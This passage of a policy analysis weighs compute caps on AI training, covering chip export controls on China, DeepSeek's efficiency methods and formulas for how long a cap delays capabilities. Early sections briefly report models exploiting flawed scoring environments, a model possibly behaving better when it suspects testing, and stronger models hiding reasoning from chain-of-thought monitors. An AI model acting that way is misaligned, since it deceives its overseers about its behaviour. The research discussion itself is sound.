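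### Kaplan's warning

Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's account, a laboratory could get around the limit by applying very heavy reinforcement learning to a smaller, cheaper pretrained model. It could even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't cover it.

Kaplan considers this riskier because reinforcement learning rewards whatever a scoring program accepts, even when the program is wrong. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which are sets of tasks with their own scoring rules. If one has a flaw, heavy training can teach the model to exploit it for high scores. Kaplan links some recent cases of bad behaviour in models to faulty environments. Pretraining has a simpler objective, and in Anthropic's experience models with stronger pretraining generalise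 better from the training meant to make them behave well.

Kaplan supports this with automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four models that went through post-training at the same time. A lower score is better. Listed from the smallest pretrained model to the largest, the scores are:

- Claude Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Claude Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Claude Fable 5.2: 2.67

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was the model most aware that it might be taking a test, so its good score may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. The four models differ in the size of their pretraining, and their scores suggest that a stronger base helps. But the scores don't show what happens when a developer applies ten times as much reinforcement learning to the same base, which a limit on pretraining would encourage.

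The opposite worry is that stronger pretraining makes models harder to supervise through their written chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that lower pretraining loss consistently lets models do more work without writing their reasoning down.

Kaplan accepts much of this. OpenAI found the same relationship in its own models and reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat less readable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Kaplan replies that better pretraining would also improve the models that monitor for bad behaviour, and judges that limiting pretraining but not reinforcement learning is the greater risk. Nobody has yet published a test that measures both dangers in the same models, so this is the judgement of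 someone with access to a lot of internal evidence and a commercial interest in the outcome.

The warning applies most strongly to limits on pretraining alone, including those that use the compute count Heim and Koessler preferred. A cap on all training compute pushes developers less strongly toward reinforcement learning, which counts toward the same cap. The developer in the table of shares would therefore stop at about 30%.

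## What developers short of chips have done

The nearest thing to a real compute cap is the US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. They limit the chips Chinese developers can get but not the size of their training runs.

### How tightly the controls bind

The 2022 rules covered chips with both high calculating speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market that calculates about as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The US banned the H800 a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

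The US has also changed its policy on the H200, which has the H100's calculating speed and more memory. It began reviewing export applications one by one in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In July the official in charge of the controls told Congress that exports so far had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation in the three months to 25 October, and in November its interim chief executive said it had stopped shipping them. By then Beijing was restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, so part of the present shortage is China's own choice.

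Chinese developers have also had several ways around the controls:

- They can keep using chips they bought before a ban. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s in 2024, after the US had banned their sale to China.
- They can rent chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips sold there end up in China.
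- They can smuggle chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses American compute without something like a duty on sellers to identify their customers.
- They can buy Chinese chips. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Each performs about as well as 0.76 of an H100, so together they equal about 690,000 H100s.

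Huawei's output falls well short of demand from Chinese companies, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad as a result. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI's full report on Huawei attributes the shortfall to a lack of high-bandwidth memory and, increasingly, to weaker chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China can supply in 2028, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

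Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Developers who can't get Western chips do train on Chinese ones, at a higher cost. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

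### How DeepSeek trained with less compute

DeepSeek's substitution is the easiest to follow because the company publishes its models and describes how it trained them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it pretrained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800 chips. The full training took 2.788 million H800 hours, while Meta reports 30.84 million H100 hours for the comparable Llama 3.1 405B.

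Nearly all of this difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters on any one token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama about 3.6 × 10²⁵, eleven times as much. The chip-hours differ by the same factor.

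Dividing these totals by the chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each of DeepSeek's H800s and 330 trillion for each of Meta's H100s, so DeepSeek got about as much work out of the restricted chip as Meta got out of the better one. DeepSeek stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which lets a chip do more operations per second. It also wrote its own code for moving data between chips, and arranged the work so that the chips sent data while they were calculating, which hid most of the delay from the H800's slow links.

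Only the mixture-of-experts design would also help a developer under a cap in FLOP, because the other methods save chip time rather than operations.

DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million comes from multiplying 2.788 million H800 hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The hours and the cost cover only the final run, and the company notes that the cost excludes earlier research and experiments.

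Later models used the same approach. The table applies the six-operations rule to pretraining, using parameter and token counts from V3's report and two newer company reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
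| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base model beats that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. It also reports that V4.1-Flash's base model is about as good as V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 5 to 10% better on tests it had held back. If the estimates in the table are right, DeepSeek matched its best base model within five months, using less than half the compute. It attributes part of the gain to better training data. In post-training, it kept its existing methods but automatically generated many more tasks for the model to practise on.

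DeepSeek also put a great deal of work into reducing the computation and memory its models need to run. While a model works through a long document, it stores intermediate results for everything it has read, and these take up scarce memory on the chips. With a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much of this memory. V4.1-Flash needs about a quarter as much of it as V4-Flash. A company short of chips has to use them efficiently for everything, whereas a ceiling on training runs would give it no reason to make its models more efficient to run.

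### What they have not made up

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI's lead over them is even larger. American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars, so the gap may widen.

Cottier and Bye estimated the size of one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the computers could use, and calculated how many Huawei chips that power would run. They estimate that the buildings in operation hold the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* entry listed the site at 1.475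 million H100-equivalents, which would lower the share to about 5.5%.

Comparing single sites does not reveal national totals, and Horinger may not stay among China's largest for long. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai has built a site with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. At full power, the site would use more than three times as much electricity as Cottier and Bye estimate for Horinger's computers. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would be enough to fill Horinger seven times.

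Horinger is still big enough for very large training runs. If one developer had all of its working chips and ran them at 30% of their top speed, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks. Colossus 2 would need less than three days. So the controls don't really stop a Chinese company from doing one large run, but they limit how many runs and experiments it can do and how many customers it can serve at once.

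#### The lag in capability

DeepSeek estimated in its V4 report that the model trailed the best American ones by about three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates of about seven months and suggests that the gap may be widening. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found a lag of roughly eight months and a widening gap, according to FeedBagel's *DeepSeek's V4 Model Shows Widening Gap with US Frontier AI*. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* also judges that the model is further behind than DeepSeek estimated.

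Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be growing. DeepSeek is more optimistic. It reports that V4.1-Flash matches the leading closed models on most benchmarks in its own tests, but that larger models are still better at scientific work that needs expert knowledge and at tasks that involve images. The weakness in expert knowledge is consistent with the smaller size of DeepSeek's models, since small models tend to recall fewer facts.

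A rough calculation suggests that a Chinese developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute has made up a factor of two to five by other means. The compute in leading training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010 and efficiency about threefold, so the leaders' effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a developer seven or eight months behind has a quarter to a fifth of the leaders' effective compute. But training compute grew little in 2025, and if the leaders gained only the threefold from efficiency, the same lag means about half their effective compute. The calculation is crude because it assumes that total spending on compute is a good guide to the size of training runs, and because DeepSeek's budget may differ from those of MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

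### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers efficient

Some people think the controls forced Chinese developers to become efficient. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, describes V4's architecture as designed to get more out of limited compute, and thinks it shows other Chinese laboratories how to do the same and how to switch to Chinese chips. DeepSeek's methods match the restrictions it faced. The H800 had slow links between chips, and DeepSeek wrote code to work around them. For V4, it calculated that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and it advises chip designers not to add much more. It tested the code on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

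DeepSeek also invented methods that any developer can use to save compute. One of them, multi-head latent attention, compresses the intermediate results a model keeps in memory. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute encourages such work.

Others think the whole field was becoming more efficient anyway, and that scarcity mainly left Chinese developers with weaker models. Google researchers published GShard, a mixture-of-experts language model, before the controls existed, and that design accounts for most of V3's saving over Llama. Meta could have used it too, but chose a conventional design. Muon, the optimiser DeepSeek used for V4, came out of the public contest to train a small GPT-2. Anthropic, which has far more compute, also trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

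Many of the biggest advances also came from companies with plenty of compute. Epoch AI gives the examples of the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models, all from OpenAI and Google.

There is good evidence that scarcity changed what Chinese researchers worked on, because a laboratory full of H100s had much less reason to write its own code for slow links. There is only weak evidence that scarcity made efficiency grow faster. If it had, Chinese models should have been catching up, unless the compute gap was also growing. Epoch AI tentatively thinks that neither the overall compute gap nor the capability gap has changed much, which would mean efficiency grew about as fast in China as in the US. The gap in the compute of the largest training runs has grown somewhat, so efficiency may have grown slightly faster in China. Acreage limits had a similarly weak effect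 on American farm yields in the 1950s.

### Why the controls are a poor experiment

Several things make it hard to tell what the controls did:

- Ideas come in from developers with more compute, as they did after OpenAI released the first reasoning model.
- Model outputs come in too. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as a developer needs to copy DeepSeek's R1.
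- Researchers cost less in China. Epoch AI puts junior salaries at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the terms of the earlier cost calculations, the input that replaces compute is cheaper there, so an American company under the same limit would probably pay more to reach the same target.
- Chinese developers may be aiming at something else. In Chan (2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that China's policymakers want to put AI to practical use rather than to build artificial general intelligence. Epoch AI adds that some Chinese laboratories may prefer to compete on price, so the lag may not measure only what they couldn't do.
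- The limit itself keeps moving. The US has banned, allowed and again restricted particular chips, Beijing has added limits of its own, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many chips each one has.

Nobody can observe how the same Chinese companies would have done with an unrestricted supply of chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, another commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and would help its laboratories close the gap with American models. Sales on that scale would have been a useful test, but shipments have been far smaller, and several large Chinese internet companies have obtained only about 10,000 H200s each.

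### What a worldwide cap would change

A cap on every developer would remove much of the help Chinese developers now get. No company could use a larger training run to find out what works or to produce a stronger model for others to copy, and nobody could legally rent extra capacity in another country.

A worldwide ceiling on the compute used in each training run would also give the richest laboratories a reason to look for methods that work below it. Chinese developers lack chips for experiments, but these laboratories would still have most of theirs, so efficiency could grow faster under such a ceiling than it has in China. A worldwide limit on chip holdings would be closer to what Chinese developers face, but laboratories would not have the outside help that Chinese developers have had, so efficiency would probably grow more slowly than it has in China.

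DeepSeek's models also give some idea of what developers can do under particular ceilings. All four in the table used less than 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining, which Al Ramiah and colleagues give as an example of a worldwide ceiling, though V4-Pro came so close that post-training may have taken it over. By DeepSeek's account, V4-Pro is roughly as capable as the best American models of about half a year earlier. A worldwide ceiling of 10²⁵ would therefore do little to keep anyone from reaching that capability, especially since DeepSeek lets people download the model and has described how it trained it. The ceiling of 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft treaty would have ruled out training any of the four.

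DeepSeek reached this level after American companies had shown it was possible, so its record is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could go beyond the best existing models with 10²⁵ FLOP.

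## How long a cap delays a fixed target

If algorithmic efficiency grows by the same factor every year, the delay from a cap takes one line to calculate. Let N be the compute that the target needs with today's methods, K the compute that the cap allows, and G the factor by which efficiency grows in a year. After t years, the target needs N/Gᵗ. The developer can reach it once N/Gᵗ has fallen to K, which gives

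delay = ln(N/K) ÷ ln G

A developer that needs 10²⁶ FLOP and may use 10²⁵ has a tenfold gap to close. If efficiency triples every year, that takes 2.303 ÷ 1.099, or about 2.1 years. Other rates give:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (very small training runs) | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 3-fold (most published estimates) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
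| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold (including post-training) | 1 year | 2 years |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the gap, so when growth is 3-fold a year, each further tenfold cut in the cap adds only 2.1 years. Slowing research lengthens the whole delay. If growth fell from 3-fold to 1.7-fold a year, both delays in the 3-fold row would double.

### Where the rates come from

Several methods put algorithmic progress near threefold a year. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.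 Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give an estimate of 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring than it looks because prices reflect the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it, and the first estimate includes gains from ever larger training runs, which a capped developer would not get. In small experiments covering 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models, or about 1.9-fold a year combined.

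The 10-fold rate is Anson Ho's guess for 2025. It covers the whole training process, including reinforcement learning, so it applies when a developer's target is the performance of a finished model. The slower rates apply when the target is for pretraining alone.

### Adjusting the formula

The delay is longer if new methods save less compute in small runs. If their savings depend on scale as much as those from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer (s = ⅓), the delay for a tenfold gap at threefold annual growth is a third longer, or 2.8 years. One-time savings shorten the delay. A developer that needs only a third to a sixth of the compute because it can copy a stronger model's outputs starts with a gap of 1.7 to 3.3 instead of 10. At the same growth rate, it closes that gap in six months to a little over a year.

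A government that wants to keep the target out of reach has to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rises. A cap that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and stays at a tenth of what the target needs would fall to about 4 × 10²² after five years if efficiency triples every year. If efficiency rises tenfold every year, the cap would fall to 10²⁰, less than the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Lowering the cap more slowly still lengthens the delay. If the cap halved every year while efficiency tripled, the gap would shrink only 1.5-fold a year, and a tenfold gap would take 5.7 years to close.

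### When the cap slows research too

The formula treats the growth of efficiency as something a cap can't touch. That may be roughly right for a ceiling on single training runs, which leaves experiments alone, but a limit on chips reduces experiments as well. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. The number β measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises, and λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. In this model, efficiency can't keep growing exponentially unless experimental compute does too.

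Now suppose a cap freezes research compute at its present level. Set today's efficiency to 1 and call its present growth rate g. With E constant, the equation becomes

dA/dt = g × A^(1−β)

and its solution is

A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

For threefold yearly growth, g is ln 3, or about 1.1. If β is 1, efficiency rises by 1.1 each year, from 1 to 2.1 to 3.2 and so on, instead of tripling. Rearranging the solution gives the time needed for a gain of c:

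t = (c^β − 1) ÷ (βg)

A tenfold gain takes 3.9 years if β is 0.5 and 8.2 years if β is 1. A hundredfold gain takes 16 years if β is 0.5 and 90 years if β is 1. Deep caps therefore delay a target much longer when research compute stops growing, whereas under the simple formula a hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold gap.

A chip limit might also cut research compute, not just freeze it. In the next table, research compute either keeps growing, stops growing, or falls to a tenth of its level and stays there. In both columns λ equals β, so efficiency and research compute grow at the same rate before the cap, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

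| Research compute | Tenfold gain, β = 0.5 | Tenfold gain, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Frozen | 3.9 years | 8.2 years |
| Cut to a tenth, then frozen | 12 years | 82 years |

Both columns fit past growth equally well, because past growth determines only the ratio of λ to β. Nobody has observed a leading laboratory working for years with constant research compute, so there is little evidence for choosing between 4 years and 8. The 82-year figure should not be taken literally, because it is based on the assumption that research can do nothing to make up for lost experiments.

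#### Adding research labour

The equation leaves out research labour, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues made this choice because compute is plausibly the main bottleneck and to keep the model simple. They warn that this assumption rules out a runaway improvement in software without more hardware. In an appendix they add labour, L, by replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α. Suppose experiments and labour count equally (α = 0.5), λ equals β, research compute is frozen and effective labour triples every year. Efficiency growth then settles at about 1.7-fold a year instead of slowing towards zero.

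AI models that do research create a feedback, because better algorithms make them better researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that, with fixed inputs, progress fades if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by less than 1%, stays exponential if it raises it by exactly 1%, and accelerates if it raises it by more. Including the feedback in the formula for t means subtracting its strength from β. Their rough calibration puts the feedback at 9%, which is 0.6 of the 15% needed for acceleration. With a β of 1, that leaves 0.4, so a tenfold gain takes 3.4 years rather than 8.2.

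If the feedback grew strong enough to bring the result to −0.5, a tenfold gain would take 1.2 years and a hundredfold gain 1.6, with research compute frozen. The freeze would then cause almost no delay. The strength of the feedback is the biggest uncertainty in the calculation, because it has been increasing.

#### Forecasts under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. They reason that because the time horizon and OpenAI's research and training compute both grew exponentially from about 2019 to 2025, their growth rates must be proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve that of the time horizon.

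Part of this argument is that time horizon rises as a constant power of training compute when the algorithms are held fixed. This was checked on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share training methods. Straight lines with a common slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families is a small sample.

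They then took OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and grow more slowly afterwards. The delays were large:

- On the old trend, models could do tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2029. With slower compute growth, this moves to 2033.
- At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years later than on the old trend.

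Harder milestones are delayed more because the easier ones arrive before the slowdown starts. Compute still grows in OpenAI's projection, so a real cap on all of a laboratory's compute would cause longer delays in this model. But the forecasts depend on the proportional rule, which developments over the past year have called into question.

### How fast efficiency grew in 2026

METR investigated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and published a partly redacted report in November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR judged that AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace continues. It was also confident that faster growth in training compute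 was not the cause, according to a passage quoted in dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, such a speed-up would have required faster growth in compute.

Capability also depends on training compute, whose growth didn't speed up, so efficiency growth must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates a factor of two to three. If efficiency used to grow threefold a year, it would grow 9-fold a year at twice the speed and 27-fold at three times the speed. A developer would then close a tenfold gap in 8 to 13 months.

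The size of the improvement gives a second estimate of the gain in efficiency. METR's graph shows Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rising by 29 points a year. Suppose training compute grew fourfold a year, in line with the long-run trend, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated. Compute then accounts for 9 points, and the other 20 correspond to about a 21-fold gain in efficiency. The estimate is rough because the 15 points come from a different version of the index and nobody outside Anthropic knows how fast its training runs grew. Some of the points may also come from models thinking longer when people use them.

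A year of fast growth doesn't show that the rate will last. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later, rather than the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In that case the speed-up would end once reinforcement learning could take no larger share of training.

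dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and suspects that the pace for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5 times the old one, plus a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. On the same rough conversion, 1.5 times the old pace would mean about a 7-fold yearly gain in efficiency and a delay of 14 months for a tenfold gap. METR had much more evidence than it could publish. Cotra reports that most of what METR found most informative is redacted, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

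#### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss also show a sharp change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to them and dated the start of the sevenfold speed-up to February 2026. Progress before then had been very slow. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, from almost three years earlier, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3.

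Loss falling seven times faster does not mean efficiency grew seven times as fast. Under the published loss formula from the previous sections, raising compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers loss by about 0.032, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.021. With a fixed method, the same yearly growth in compute should produce shrinking gains, so a faster fall needs much more compute, much better methods, or both. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and nobody has published a loss formula for that code, so the figures can't be converted into a yearly growth factor.

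In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a less dramatic explanation than faster research. gw recalls that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements, and then did several successively larger runs on chips it had not been able to use well before. Five or six months seem to have passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months.

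gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but thinks other explanations have to do better than it. It fits the timing well. If it is right, the fast line mixes new progress with progress from earlier years that had not yet shown up in a model. On the two fitted lines, loss fell about twice as fast over the four years as a whole as it did before the break, so the long-run rate may have changed much less than the break suggests. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out text is small.

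#### Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOP

Sam McCandlish has said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including reinforcement learning. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore causes no delay for a target that one of those models has reached. A cap of 10²⁵ leaves a gap of less than tenfold, which takes at most 2.1 years to close at threefold annual growth and at most a year at tenfold. Many of the models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so their gaps would be smaller.

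Anthropic was already below 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025. It told Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger, but most of the 2026 models stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP while becoming far more capable. This suggests that efficiency grew fast, but we can't tell how fast, because training compute could have grown severalfold between the two years without any run reaching 10²⁶ FLOP.

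### Why a short pause delays so little

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Eli Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

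The six-week delay shrinks to a few days largely because research continues during the pause. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, six weeks of research cut the compute needed for a given target by 23%. A 13-week training run with the same target would then take ten weeks, so the developer would recover half the delay on its next model. It could also use the idle chips for experiments, and later models would hardly be delayed.

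Waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model for its own research, slow the feedback itself. Anthropic has committed to 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median delays, assuming that companies keep to the wait throughout:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
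|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The calculation assumes that AI research speeds up very quickly, so the figures are of little use for estimating delays in a slower world. A pause on one run sets a developer back some weeks, whereas a lasting cap keeps every later run small, so the developer has to make up the whole gap through efficiency.

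### The fixed target and the frontier

So far the target has been something developers could reach today without the cap. If the target is beyond today's best models, developers would have to wait for it even without the cap, so the delay it causes is the wait with the cap minus the wait without it.

Suppose the largest training runs use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Grok 4's did, and would grow fourfold a year without a cap, while efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute would then grow twelvefold a year. A worldwide ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP that did not slow research would leave only the threefold growth in efficiency:

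| Compute the target needs with today's methods | Wait without a cap | Wait with a ceiling of 10²⁵ | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | none | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.3 years | 4.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.2 years | 6.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.1 years | 8.4 years | 6.3 years |

Developers still reach every target eventually under a cap, but the cap delays more distant targets longer. Each year a cap is in place, the best models fall about seven months further behind where they would have been without it. A cap may therefore provide little protection against a capability that existing models nearly have, but slow progress at the frontier much more.

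The delay depends on how fast training runs would have grown without the cap. If they had stayed at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap would delay every target beyond today's frontier by 3.6 years. Faster efficiency growth also shortens the delays. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training runs still grew fourfold, the delay for the most distant target in the table would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6.

### What happens when the cap ends

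A cap that lasts a few years may let developers make sudden progress when it ends. Larsen and colleagues raised this objection to a limit on pretraining loss, under which a company that has reached the limit can't use any better methods it finds. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is similarly concerned that laboratories could spend the time under such a limit finding better ways to train.

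Under a ceiling in FLOP, developers still use each new method in their next permitted run, but their ability to do larger runs goes unused. If a ceiling of 10²⁵ ended tomorrow and a company could at once train with 5 × 10²⁶, its training compute would rise 50-fold, worth about 25 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is a little less than Anthropic's gain over the past year. If the ceiling instead lasted four more years while the largest run that companies could afford grew fourfold a year, the rise would be about 12,800-fold, worth about 60 points.

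Some methods would also become more valuable in the larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that reduces the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold at 10²⁵. Laboratories under a cap might already have such methods without knowing how good they are. The laboratories would have to test them at the larger size first, so this part of the jump would come later.

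The size of the jump depends on whether companies already own the chips. Under a cap on single training runs, they can still buy chips for experiments and customers, although they have one less reason to build very large connected clusters. After a limit on chip holdings ended, they would first have to order chips and build data centres with enough power for them, which takes longer than starting a bigger run.

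Freezing research compute would also slow efficiency gains. After four years, efficiency would have risen about 5-fold if β is 1, or 10-fold if β is 0.5, compared with 81-fold if it had kept tripling every year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, though, that loss is not permanent. If research compute returned to its old path, efficiency would grow unusually fast, because many easy improvements would remain to be found, and the gap would halve within months. So the lasting part of the delay would come mainly from chips that nobody had built.

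The closest thing to a real example is OpenAI, which, by gw's account, seems to have turned two years of research and spare computing capacity into better pretraining within about half a year. The match is only partial, because OpenAI was free to expand reinforcement learning all along and only its own technical problems kept its pretraining runs from growing. Still, the example suggests that the jump would take months and be spread over several increasingly large runs.

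A government could extend the delay further by raising the ceiling in steps. If it raised a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP fourfold every six months, developers would have to wait three steps, or a year and a half, to exceed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors could test the new models after each step.
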